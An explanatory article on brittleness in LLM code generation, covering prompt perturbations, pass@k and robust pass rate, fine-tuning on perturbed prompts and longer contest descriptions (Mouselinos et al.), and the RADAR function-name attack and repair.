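# Adversarial training and longer task descriptions as remedies for brittle code generation

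## What brittle code generation is and how it is measured

In code generation, a language model writes a computer program, usually from a description in ordinary English. It is brittle when a small change to the request that doesn't change the task, such as a typo or a new function name, makes the model write a wrong program where it had written a right one. Researchers have tried two main changes to the training data to fix this. They train the model on deliberately altered requests, or they add examples with longer task descriptions. Whether either remedy appears to work depends heavily on which alterations a study uses and how it scores the results.

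### From prompt to program

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, continuing from a text called the prompt. For code, the prompt usually contains the first line of a function, which gives its name and the names of its inputs; a description of the task in a docstring, Python's built-in form of documentation; and often a few example inputs with their correct outputs. The model then generates the body of the function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used this format to test Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The model receives the prompt as a single sequence, and nothing in the procedure marks the description as more important than the function's name. Training gives weight to whatever helped predict the code that came next.

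Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. Each step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the example program becomes a little more probable given its prompt. Chen and colleagues started from general-purpose GPT models that solved almost none of their test problems. Fine-tuning on 159 gigabytes of Python raised the largest model's solve rate to 28.8%, and a second round on correct, self-contained functions raised it to 37.7%.

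### Superficial cues

A superficial cue is a feature of the prompt that a model relies on in place of the task's meaning. Descriptive function names are likely cues, since a function called `decimal_to_binary` has much the same body wherever it appears in public code. In *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023) divide a prompt into a name, a description and examples. They argue that if a model fails once the name becomes "func", it had understood neither the description nor the examples and was probably reproducing code that it had seen under a similar name. *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's correctness on one problem fell from 100% to 0% when the function had a dummy name. Examples can matter as much. In a case from *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2*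 (2022), the task was to find the largest even number in a range, and the generated code was wrong once the examples were removed.

Karmakar, D'Ambros and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration of brittleness in *Codex Hacks HackerRank*. They tested Codex on 115 Python problems from the programming site HackerRank. It solved 111 with no worked examples in the prompt and all 115 with up to three. They then changed the objective in 20 problems where this was easy to do, and Codex failed 17 of them, often by answering the original problem. For example, when a problem that asked for the sum of a set's elements was changed to ask for the product, Codex still wrote the program for the sum.

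The test covered only 20 problems and one model, and HackerRank solutions were common on GitHub, where Codex got its training data. But a product is no harder to program than a sum, so difficulty cannot explain that failure. Two more tests by Karmakar and colleagues suggest that Codex was recalling solutions it had seen in training. They removed the input and output specifications from 100 problems, and Codex's code still matched the missing specifications in 84. They also cut 88 problems down to a first sentence that stated no objective, and Codex still produced a full working solution to 33.

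Those 33 solutions complicate the measurement of brittleness. A model that has memorised a problem can still answer it correctly after words are removed from the prompt, so a test that only deletes or garbles words will score that model as robust. Changing the task exposes the memorisation. The reliance on names has also been found since 2022. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports double-digit losses of accuracy for nearly all the models it tested, including large ones, after obscuring the names in existing code, although that experiment concerned reading code rather than writing it from a description.

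### The problems and the perturbations

Two sets of problems, HumanEval and MBPP, recur throughout this research. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's 164 Python problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many public ones. The problems have an average of 7.7 unit tests each, which are small programs that check the output for a given input. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short tasks written by crowdworkers. Most of the tasks have a one-sentence description, and each has three tests.

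Some MBPP descriptions were vague, and Austin and colleagues edited a subset by hand. On 100 problems that exist in both forms, their model scored 63% on the original versions and 79% on the edited ones. The editing also fixed odd function signatures and mismatched tests, so better wording does not account for the whole gain, but a poor score on a short description is partly due to the description itself.

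Passing the tests does not prove a program correct either. HumanEval+ extends HumanEval with about 764 more test cases per problem to catch wrong programs that the original tests miss, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) still uses it. Both original benchmarks are now easy for the best models. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks scores, lists several models at 95 to 97% on HumanEval in spring 2026. Memorised test problems are still a concern on newer benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination, the leaking of test material into training data, as a reason to switch to another benchmark.

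A perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a prompt. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) collects more than 30 kinds of perturbation for HumanEval and MBPP and sorts them into four classes.

| Class | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Wording or spelling of the docstring | "Write a function" becomes "Wrihe a function" |
| Function name | Style, spelling or wording of the name | `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong` |
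| Code syntax | Structure or variable names of code in the prompt | A `for` loop becomes an equivalent `while` loop |
| Code format | Layout of code in the prompt | One long line becomes two |

Perturbing syntax and format requires existing code, so Wang and colleagues put the first half of a correct solution into the prompt and had the model finish it. They also had five people judge whether the alterations kept the meaning, and for 90% of the pairs a majority said they kept it exactly. The remaining 10% is large enough to matter. In one of the paper's own examples, automatic synonym substitution changes "in a string" to "in a chain", which might well confuse a programmer too.

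Perturbations also differ in what they do to the correct answer. A function from HumanEval shows how:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1."""
    return [i + 1 for i in l]
```

The first two lines are the prompt (without its examples) and the last is a correct completion. Misspelling "elements" leaves the last line correct, and so does renaming the function `func`, because the body never mentions the function's name. These perturbations are answer-preserving. Renaming the input `l` to `numbers` is answer-changing, because the old last line would crash and the correct completion now has to loop over `numbers`. The same kind of change can fall in either category depending on the program. For example, a merge sort that calls itself needs a new body when its name changes. *CodeFort* (2024) organises its training method around this distinction and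 uses the terms context-free and context-sensitive. The HackerRank variants are an extreme case of answer-changing perturbation because the task itself is different.

### Three scores

The basic score is pass@1, the share of problems for which one generated program passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues define it as a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes. They draw *n* programs for a problem, count the *c* that pass, and average this quantity over all problems:

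$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* randomly chosen programs all fail. With *k* = 1, the expression in brackets reduces to *c*/*n*. Many robustness studies simplify further by taking the model's most probable token at every step, which yields a single program per problem.

The robust pass rate applies a stricter rule. Wang and colleagues make *s* perturbed versions of each problem and count the problem as solved only if the model solves every version. With one program per prompt, and with $z_{ij}$ equal to 1 if the model solves version *j* of problem *i* and 0 if it does not, the rate over *N* problems is

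$$\text{robust pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min(z_{i1}, \dots, z_{is})$$

The relative drop then expresses the loss as a share of the clean score:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{perturbed score}}{\text{clean score}}$$

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 clean problems. When given one perturbed version of each, it solves 40, a relative drop of (50 − 40)/50, or 20%. When the same model is given ten versions of each, it solves all ten for only 15 problems, a drop of (50 − 15)/50, or 70%. If each version of a solvable problem had an independent 20% chance of failure, the model would solve all ten versions for only about 5 of the 50 problems (0.8 to the tenth power is 0.107). Solving all ten for 15 problems would therefore suggest that the failures cluster on certain problems.

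CodeGen-16B-mono, a 2022 model with 16 billion parameters, solved 30.5% of clean HumanEval problems. Its robust pass rate was 12.8% under description perturbations, a relative drop of 58%, and 21.3% under function-name perturbations, a drop of 30%. The model had more opportunities to fail on descriptions, because that score pools ten kinds of perturbation with five random versions of each, against six kinds for names. The two drops therefore don't show that descriptions are twice as fragile as names. Comparing names with code syntax is fairer because each has six kinds of perturbation, and the drop for syntax was 71%.

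Relative drop does not show how many problems go from wrong to right. For the same model, more than a third of HumanEval problems changed outcome under description perturbations, and roughly as many went from wrong to right in at least one version as went from right to wrong. Some of the apparent damage is therefore just instability. Relative drop can also improve only because the clean score has fallen, which is a reason to report the clean and perturbed scores alongside it.

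### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

ReCode's perturbations are random. An attack, by contrast, is an automatic procedure that searches for perturbations on which a given model fails, and adversarial training puts the results of such a search into the training data. Its standard formulation comes from image recognition, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

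$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct answer and δ for a perturbation from a permitted set *S*. The loss *L* is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The inner part holds the weights fixed and searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part changes the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed input. The worst perturbation may change after the update, so the search has to start again.

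For images, *S* might allow each pixel to change by a tiny amount. The search shifts all the pixels at once in several small steps, following the gradient of the loss and returning to the permitted range if it leaves. Mądry and colleagues used this method to train a network that kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under their strongest attacks. On small colour photographs, the figure was 46%. Any guarantee from the formula covers only perturbations inside *S*.

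Text cannot be changed in such small steps. A gradient step from one word lands between words, so the search must round to a real word, which may lower the loss. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a function with two inputs has 100 million possible renamings. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, call this kind of input space discrete and sparse, meaning that only finitely many other descriptions lie within any given distance of a description. Text has no equivalent of a change too faint to see. Replacing "sum" with "product" changes only one word, but it makes the formula's fixed *y* the wrong answer. Any perturbation that changes the correct answer has this problem, so the training program has to change along with the prompt. In code generation, searching for actual failures is also slow,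 because the model must write a program for every candidate description and the tests must run on it.

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, found a partial way round these obstacles. They prepared altered programs in advance, left blanks for the new names or strings, and used gradients during training only to fill the blanks. Their models predicted a function's name from its body rather than generating code, but the results show how much more harmful a change becomes when an attack searches for the text to insert. Inserting a print statement with random text lowered one model's F1 score, which combines the precision and completeness of the predicted name, by 3.8 points from 41.4. When the attack chose the text, the score fell by 10.2 points. Renaming parameters lowered it by 0.3 points with random names and 4.7 points with names the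 attack chose.

Training on perturbed data omits the search. Researchers alter the examples by fixed or random rules, mix them into the training set and fine-tune as usual. This takes little compute and is easy to combine with any model, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that random alterations can be far milder than the worst ones available. Many papers nevertheless call this method adversarial training. A middle course is to search once for perturbations that defeat the original model and then train on those, without searching again as the weights change.

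### Two controls

All of these methods involve extra training, and extra training on code helps by itself. Austin and colleagues gained about 10 percentage points on MBPP, across most model sizes, by fine-tuning on just 374 ordinary examples. If a model solves 30% of perturbed problems before training on perturbed data and 40% afterwards, the perturbations contributed nothing if the same amount of fine-tuning on similar unperturbed examples would also have produced 40%. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) control for this in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* by comparing the original model with one version fine-tuned on clean data and another fine-tuned on perturbed data.

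The other control is a held-out perturbation, a kind that appears in testing but never in training. A model trained on thousands of swapped letters may learn to handle them but still depend just as much on descriptive function names. A held-out test for that model would use paraphrases or renamed functions, not new random typos produced by the same rule as those in its training data.

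## Removing names, keywords and examples: the experiment that tested both remedies

In 2023 Mouselinos and colleagues tested both remedies in one study. They fine-tuned small models on perturbed prompts, then added programming-contest problems with much longer descriptions. The perturbed prompts produced small gains over clean fine-tuning. Adding the contest problems produced almost no gain without perturbations and some extra gain with them. But it also changed several things besides length, so the study doesn't show that length caused the extra gain.

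### What the perturbations remove

Mouselinos and colleagues call the name, description and examples in a prompt its "blocks of influence", and they count the function's inputs as part of the name block. They find the boundaries with simple text patterns, such as `def` for the start of the name and `>>>` for an example. MBPP prompts have no examples, so they generated three per problem from the reference solutions.

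They then applied four changes:

- **Anonymize** replaces the function's name with `func`, in the examples as well as in the first line.
- **Drop one** deletes one keyword from the description. The test runs once for each keyword that is eligible.
- **Drop all** deletes every eligible keyword at once.
- **Drop examples** deletes the example block.

They also combined anonymizing with each of the other three. They never altered the description and the examples together, since a model might then lack the information to solve the task. The choice of "func" does not seem to matter, because "action", "do_stuff" and "XYZ" gave the same results.

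The authors blame memorised code when a model fails without the function's name. If it fails without a keyword, they suspect that it relied on particular words and could not fill the gap from context. If it fails without examples, they infer that it had only a rough idea of the task and needed the examples to choose between candidate programs. A pass-or-fail score cannot confirm any of these explanations. For example, a function's name is also legitimate evidence about what the function should do, so a model that had not memorised the code could still fail without it.

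The best evidence for memorisation comes from CodeParrot, a family of small models whose training data is public. Mouselinos and colleagues searched that data for the sources of five wrong answers. One prompt described a function named `add` that returns the sum of `s` and `p`. The largest CodeParrot model wrote code that appended `s` to a list, much like code in its training files. When the name was changed to `func`, it correctly wrote `return s + p`. For a function named `tostring`, it wrote a call that works only on XML objects, but without the name it wrote the plain conversion described in the prompt. Because names can cause errors like these, the scores for anonymized prompts are net figures, in which some programs get worse and a few get better.

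### How the method chooses keywords

Deleting words at random would make many tasks unsolvable, so the method tries to delete only words whose information survives elsewhere in the prompt. It represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with related meanings near each other, and compares two embeddings *u* and *v* by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

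A value of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. The selection then goes as follows.

1. KeyBert, a small model for extracting keywords, proposes single words and pairs of words from the description. The authors first fine-tuned it on CodeParrot's training data so that its proposals would suit code.
2. The method compares each proposal with the words "Python", "Programming", "Code" and "Variable". A proposal that scores below 0.7 against all of them counts as unrelated to coding and drops out.
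3. The method compares each remaining proposal with the prompt's other words, leaving out the other candidates. The proposal becomes eligible for deletion only if at least one of those words scores above 0.7. If a keyword occurs several times, the first occurrence stays.
4. For keywords that name a type of input, such as "list" or "integer", the method also looks for that type in the name block and the examples. A match makes the keyword eligible.

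The paper's worked example is a function that reverses a list and returns its second item. KeyBert extracts the keywords "reverse", "list", "return" and "second". The method keeps "second" because it fails the comparison with coding words. "Reverse" and "return" pass, but the method keeps them too because nothing else in the prompt has a similar meaning. It can delete only "list". That word also appears in the function's name and input type, and the examples contain lists, so a programmer would lose little information without it.

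A harder case shows the kind of failure the method is meant to expose. The task is to combine two strings of 1s and 0s with XOR, which gives 1 wherever the digits differ. Bloom, a large multilingual model from 2022, solved it by going through the strings digit by digit. The method then deleted "two strings", "binary" and "as a string" from the description. The function's first line still declared both inputs and the output to be strings, and the example still showed '010' and '110' giving '100'. Bloom now converted each string to a decimal number and applied XOR to those numbers. By coincidence, this gives the right answer on the example in the prompt, but for '11' and '10' it returns '1' instead of '01'.

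The filter works on words, so it can miss a deletion that removes part of an instruction but leaves the same word elsewhere in the prompt. One description told the model to reverse the case of each letter and, if there were no letters, to reverse the string. The deletion removed "reverse" from the first instruction, leaving it only in the second. A reader can probably still work out the task from the rest of the sentence, but has to guess.

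Combining the changes creates a larger problem. In the paper's pseudocode, the method lists the deletable keywords before it replaces the function's name, so a keyword whose only other trace is in that name can disappear completely. Mouselinos and colleagues point out that this does not happen with "list" in their worked example, because the input type and the examples still convey the information. They describe no check that would prevent it in general.

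### Did the altered prompts still make sense?

To check that the altered prompts remained reasonable, the authors used Codex v2 to compute the log probability of the prompts for 200 HumanEval and MBPP problems before and after the change. Their similarity score is 100 minus the percentage change in log probability. If the original prompt had a log probability of −200 and the altered one −210.8, the score would be 94.6%.

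That is the average score for the strongest change, anonymizing plus dropping all keywords. Without the filter for surviving information, the same change scored 78.4%. Anonymizing alone scored 98.5%. Dropping one keyword scored 97.3% with the filter and 84.2% without it, so the filter makes the prompts more natural.

A high score means that a language model assigns the altered prompt about the same probability as the original, not that both describe the same task. Replacing "sum" with "product" would probably score well, even though it changes which program is correct. Mouselinos and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated texts can have similar probabilities, so they apply the check only to small changes. But they had no people judge the prompts, whereas ReCode used five, and the model that scored them was one of the models being tested.

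The check also leaves out the prompts without examples, which most needed checking, because removing so much text changes the log probability too much for a fair comparison. One task was to remove the vowels from a string, and only the examples made it explicit that capital vowels count. Without the examples, Codex v2 removed only lower-case vowels. A person might well have done the same, so part of the loss from dropping examples reflects an incomplete specification.

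### What the models lost

The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval for the largest tested version of each model, averaged over ten runs with different random seeds. InCoder was trained to fill gaps in code using the text on both sides, and CodeGen is a code model further trained on Python.

| Prompt | CodeParrot 1.5B | InCoder 6B | CodeGen 6B | Bloom 176B | Codex v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 15.2 | 26.1 | 16.4 | 49.4 |
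| Anonymize | 3.8 | 11.6 | 18.2 | 14.0 | 44.5 |
| Drop one | 3.9 | 12.1 | 18.4 | 12.8 | 36.0 |
| Drop all | 3.6 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 37.1 |
| Drop examples | 3.7 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 15.2 | 41.4 |
| Anonymize + drop one | 3.3 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 29.8 |
| Anonymize + drop all | 2.1 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 10.3 | 24.2 |
| Anonymize + drop examples | 3.7 | 11.2 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 34.1 |

Every model scored lower under every change. Mouselinos and colleagues reported an average relative drop of 19% for anonymizing, 15% for removing one keyword, 22% for removing all keywords and 15% for removing the examples. Anonymizing and removing all keywords together lowered scores by about 40%. These averages cover both benchmarks, and both pass@1 and pass@100.

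The models differed in which cues they depended on. CodeGen lost 7.9 points when its functions became anonymous, while Codex lost 4.9. Codex was far more sensitive to the description, losing 13.4 points when a single keyword was deleted. With 100 attempts per problem (pass@100), Codex solved 91.4% of the original problems and 90.4% of the anonymized ones, while CodeGen fell from 65.8% to 37.3%. Memorised code tied to function names therefore explains little of Codex's loss, though it may explain much of CodeGen's.

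Neither a larger model nor a different training method removed the problem. The researchers had expected InCoder to be less affected because it was trained to fill in gaps, but the strongest change halved its score. It also halved the score of Codex, which they estimate to be about thirty times larger.

Some small differences in the table deserve little weight. Codex did slightly better with all keywords removed than with only one removed, which makes no sense if each deletion takes away a useful hint. The authors repeated the one-keyword test for every eligible keyword but do not explain how they combined the results. CodeParrot's scores are too low to fall much. Its original 4.1% is about 7 of the 164 problems, and anonymizing lowered it by the equivalent of half a problem.

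The paper's illustrations are also less reliable than its scores. Three programs that it presents as correct answers to the original prompts fail an example in those prompts. One task is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The paper contrasts a program that Codex wrote with the examples present, which it presents as correct, with a naive one that Codex wrote without them. As printed, both programs compare only neighbouring numbers and give the wrong answer on the second example. The other two programs are a test for sums of four even numbers, which wrongly accepts 4, and a test for cubes, which wrongly rejects −1. The scores come from running test programs and do not depend on these illustrations, but the illustrations cannot support the claim that removing the examples exposed poor reasoning.

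The models in the table date from 2021 and 2022, but later ones still use function names as cues. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 LeetCode problems. With 90% of the prompt deleted, the median pass rate stayed above 85% if the function kept its descriptive name, but fell to 65% if the name was neutral. Both rates are high for such short prompts, which suggests that the models had seen the problems before. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), which mostly used tasks about existing code, reports that sensitivity to names was pervasive in the models it evaluated. Misleading names generally did more damage than anonymous ones.

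### Fine-tuning on perturbed prompts

To test adversarial training, Mouselinos and colleagues applied their changes to MBPP problems and fine-tuned three CodeParrot models, with 110 million, 350 million and 1.5 billion parameters, on the modified problems. They computed the loss only on the solution, so the models learned to give the reference program a high probability even when the prompt lacked a telling name, a keyword or the examples. They then tested the models on HumanEval, which shares no problems with MBPP.

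The authors describe this as inspired by adversarial training, but it is training on perturbed data, with no search against the model. As a control, they fine-tuned a second set of models on the same MBPP problems without perturbations. The results for the largest model were:

| HumanEval prompt | pass@1: before | Clean fine-tuning | Perturbed fine-tuning | pass@100: before | Clean fine-tuning | Perturbed fine-tuning |
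|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Anonymize | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Drop one | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 14.1 |
| Drop all | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 12.3 |
| Drop examples | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 15.1 |
| Anonymize + drop one | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Anonymize + drop all | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
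| Anonymize + drop examples | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 13.7 |

Fine-tuning on perturbed examples raised pass@100 on altered prompts by 0.6 to 1.9 points over clean fine-tuning, with an average gain of 1.1 points. This recovered part of the drop caused by the alterations. For example, anonymizing had lowered pass@100 by 5.3 points, and the training recovered 1.3 of them. Scores on the original prompts did not change.

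Pass@1 gains ranged from 0 to 0.3 points. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points, so the largest gain is half a problem, too small for a user who asks for one program to notice.

The authors conclude that larger models benefit more. This holds for pass@100, where the average gain over clean fine-tuning was 0.4 points for the smallest model, 0.6 for the middle one and 1.1 for the largest. At pass@1 the order reverses, with average gains of 0.19, 0.16 and 0.11 points. Because the differences are so small, both trends are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

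The control also has a weakness. Clean fine-tuning barely changed the largest model's scores, with a difference of 0.1 points in one cell of the table and none in the others. Perhaps ordinary MBPP examples teach nothing useful for HumanEval, or perhaps the training barely changed the model. MBPP has fewer than 1,000 problems, and Mouselinos and colleagues set a tenth of them aside for validation and used batches of 64, so one pass through the clean data takes about 14 updates, at a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Perturbation can turn one problem into several training examples, and MBPP problems have four keywords on average. The paper does not give the number of altered copies, so the perturbed models may have had considerably more training than the control models.

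The significance tests do not settle this. They compare the model fine-tuned on perturbed data with the original model, but isolating the effect of the perturbations requires comparing it with the model fine-tuned on clean data. The two baselines are nearly the same here because clean fine-tuning changed so little. The scores are averages of 15 runs, but the authors do not say whether they trained each model 15 times or trained it once and sampled from it 15 times. If they trained each model only once, the tests would miss any variation between training runs.

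### Adding contest problems

A source code file contains many short, self-contained functions, so the relevant context keeps changing. Mouselinos and colleagues suggest that training on such files teaches a model to focus narrowly. The second remedy, longer task descriptions in English, might widen that focus and let the model recover a missing keyword from elsewhere in the prompt.

They tested this on the 560-million-parameter version of Bloom because it was trained on general language rather than specially for code. For long descriptions, they used the 8,139 training problems with Python 3 solutions from DeepMind Code Contests, a collection of programming competition problems. These descriptions have an average length of 1,480, apparently in characters, compared with 235 for MBPP and 449 for HumanEval.

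The experiment compared four fine-tuned versions of Bloom. Two were trained on MBPP alone and two on MBPP with contest problems, in each case one with perturbations and one without. None was trained on contest problems alone. Each cell below gives pass@1 and then pass@100 on HumanEval.

| HumanEval prompt | Before | MBPP, clean | MBPP, perturbed | MBPP + contests, clean | MBPP + contests, perturbed |
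|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.7 / 12.1 | 3.6 / 12.1 | 3.6 / 12.1 | 3.6 / 12.0 | 3.6 / 12.0 |
| Anonymize | 2.5 / 10.7 | 2.5 / 10.7 | 3.0 / 10.9 | 2.6 / 10.8 | 3.6 / 11.3 |
| Drop one | 3.1 / 10.3 | 3.1 / 10.3 | 3.6 / 10.9 | 3.1 / 10.3 | 3.6 / 10.9 |
| Drop all | 2.4 / 9.2 | 2.3 / 9.1 | 2.4 / 9.1 | 2.3 / 9.1 | 2.9 / 9.7 |
| Drop examples | 3.0 / 11.0 | 3.0 / 11.0 | 3.0 / 11.3 | 3.0 / 11.0 | 3.0 / 11.5 |
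| Anonymize + drop one | 1.9 / 7.8 | 1.9 / 7.8 | 2.3 / 9.1 | 1.9 / 7.8 | 2.4 / 9.7 |
| Anonymize + drop all | 1.8 / 7.0 | 1.8 / 7.0 | 1.8 / 7.2 | 1.8 / 7.0 | 2.3 / 8.3 |
| Anonymize + drop examples | 2.4 / 9.7 | 2.4 / 9.7 | 2.9 / 10.3 | 2.4 / 9.7 | 3.0 / 11.4 |

Adding thousands of long contest problems to clean MBPP, which tests the second remedy by itself, had essentially no effect on robustness. The column for this combination is almost identical to the one for clean MBPP alone. On altered prompts, the two differ only for anonymized functions, by 0.1 points at both pass@1 and pass@100.

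Training on perturbed MBPP problems improved average scores over training on clean ones by 0.3 points at pass@1 and 0.5 at pass@100. Adding the contest problems raised these gains to 0.5 and 1.0 points, about twice as much, even though the contest problems had not helped without perturbations.

The best single result was on anonymized prompts, where pass@1 rose from 2.5% to 3.6%, a gain of 1.1 points, or fewer than two HumanEval problems. The new score matched the fine-tuned model's score on the original prompts, so the relative drop fell from 32% to zero, which makes the small gain look like a complete cure. Under the strongest change, which anonymized the prompts and dropped all keywords, the model with both remedies scored only 2.3%.

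Mouselinos and colleagues also tried the contest problems on CodeParrot models. They call those experiments "unfruitful" and report no scores. They suggest that CodeParrot's Python-only training and different architecture were responsible, but they tested neither explanation. The positive result for the combination therefore comes from one small model, and they did not reproduce it on CodeParrot.

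### What else changed with the contest problems

Adding the contest problems increased the number of training problems about ninefold. The authors also tripled the learning rate, from 0.00001 to 0.00003, and increased the batch size from 64 to 256. Before counting any altered copies, one pass through the combined data takes about 32 updates instead of 14. They chose these settings by searching over several values, which is reasonable if the aim is the best possible model. But as a result, the two versions of Bloom differ in how much they trained as well as in what they trained on.

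Contest problems also often require the solver to devise an efficient algorithm, while MBPP problems mostly spell out what to implement. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), who assembled the contest collection, describe the problem statements in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* as several paragraphs long, with a background story that is typically unrelated to the problem. The reader has to pick out the actual task, the input and output format, and the limits on input size. The small models in the experiment solved almost none of the contest problems, so these were not used for testing.

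The form of the solutions matters too. A typical contest solution is a complete program that reads input and prints output. In one problem that Li and colleagues reproduce, the task is to determine whether one string can be produced by typing another and sometimes pressing backspace. The solution their own model generated defines no function, so there is no descriptive function name to rely on. Training on programs like this could teach a model to work from the description, whether long or short, which would fit the improvement on anonymized prompts. It is uncertain whether Bloom was trained on the problems in this form, because Mouselinos and colleagues refer to "functions to be completed" and do not describe converting programs into functions.

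Another ambiguity in the paper, perhaps the most important, is whether the perturbed version of the combined data contained perturbed contest problems or only perturbed MBPP problems. The authors ran their keyword method on the contest problems, since they report an average of nine keywords for each. If they also perturbed those problems, the combined version had many times more perturbed training examples than the version with MBPP alone. The extra gain could then come from applying the first remedy at a larger scale. This would also explain why the same contest problems did not help in their clean form.

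The significance tests again address a different comparison. For Bloom, they compare the original model with the one that received both remedies. The question about length depends on the difference between the two perturbed versions, with and without contest problems, and the paper reports no test of that difference.

There is also no direct evidence that the model's focus widened. The researchers plotted attention weights, which indicate how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it generates the next, for a CodeParrot model before and after fine-tuning. They found only minor differences and no clear pattern. Attention plots are hard to interpret, so this result neither supports nor refutes the conjecture.

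A cleaner experiment would keep the problems, solutions, number of examples and training settings fixed, and vary only the length of the descriptions.

### Were any perturbations held out?

The fine-tuned models were tested on new problems, but with the same kinds of perturbation they had seen in training. Mouselinos and colleagues generated both sets of prompts with the same framework, keyword filter and replacement name. A model could learn to read the description closely when it sees `func`, and still follow a misleading name such as `sort_list` on a task that doesn't involve sorting. The researchers tried other neutral names, but only to measure how much anonymizing hurts, and they report no such test for the fine-tuned models. They also did not test these models on typos, paraphrases or synonyms. The gains therefore show that the training helps on new problems when the alterations are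 familiar. The researchers warn that these gains may not carry over to real programming assistants.

### RADAR: repairing the name instead of the model

Another way to handle a bad function name is to replace it before the model sees it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *How Important are Good Method Names in Neural Code Generation?*, built RADAR, a system that includes an attack on function names and a repair for them.

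The attack splits a name into words and lists replacements for each. It creates these by deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, substituting a similar-looking character, or using a word with a related meaning. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the most successful candidates, then searches for the name that makes the generated code least similar to the reference program. In one case, `most_common_item` became `msot_common_term`.

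The repair replaces the given function name with one generated from the description. It first searches a large collection of existing functions for the one with the most similar description. It then passes that function's name and description, along with the input description, to a model trained to generate names. The code model needs no further training.

Yang and colleagues tested this on HumanEval with three models of up to 3 billion parameters. They removed the examples from the prompts, because the examples would have revealed the original name. The scores are pass@1:

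| Model | Original name | `foo` | Attacked name | Repaired name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | 18.9 | 15.9 | 12.8 | 18.3 |
| CodeGen | 21.3 | 17.7 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| CodeT5+ | 22.0 | 20.7 | 12.2 | 20.1 |

Names altered by the attack did more damage than the uninformative `foo`, so testing with anonymized names understates how much a bad name can mislead a model. The repair recovered between 5.5 and 9.8 points. These gains are much larger than those from fine-tuning on perturbed prompts, but the two studies used different models and alterations, and RADAR's models had more performance to lose.

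The repair also works because it doesn't use the name in the prompt, so no attack on the name can affect it, including kinds of attack that nobody has tried yet. Its scores are therefore the same when the original name was good. If it were used on every prompt, Replit would solve about one fewer HumanEval problem, CodeT5+ about three fewer, and CodeGen one more.

Yang and colleagues also compared the repair with retraining, but only on other datasets. Those datasets have no tests, so they had to score the generated code by its similarity to a reference program. Their retraining method, ACCENT, hides function names during training so that the model depends on them less. For CodeT5, a smaller model, the attack lowered the similarity score on Java code from 46.1 to 31.6. Retraining raised it to 37.4, and the repair raised it to 46.1.

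The repair gives the model better names but does not reduce its dependence on them. It therefore requires a description good enough to generate a name from. The repair does not remedy missing keywords, and a perturbed description could result in a misleading name, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

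## Whether length itself helps

Adding long contest problems to Bloom's training data had no effect by itself and seemed to help only when combined with perturbations. Other research offers some evidence on how longer descriptions affect code models, but most of it varies the length of the task description in a trained model's prompt rather than in its training data.

### Length, detail and completeness

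A longer description can bring more words, more detail or more complete information. Suppose the task is "Return the average of the scores in the list", and one of the tests supplies an empty list and expects 0. Each of these sentences would lengthen the description:

| What it adds | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Words | "Teachers often wonder how a class did, and averages are a popular way to find out." |
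| Detail | "Add the scores together and divide by how many there are." |
| Missing information | "If the list is empty, return 0." |

The sentence about teachers is padding. A competent programmer would know to add and divide without the instruction, though a weak model might not. But without the rule about empty lists, even an excellent programmer would have to guess which output would pass the test. A description is complete if it and the rest of the prompt together contain every fact that the correct program depends on.

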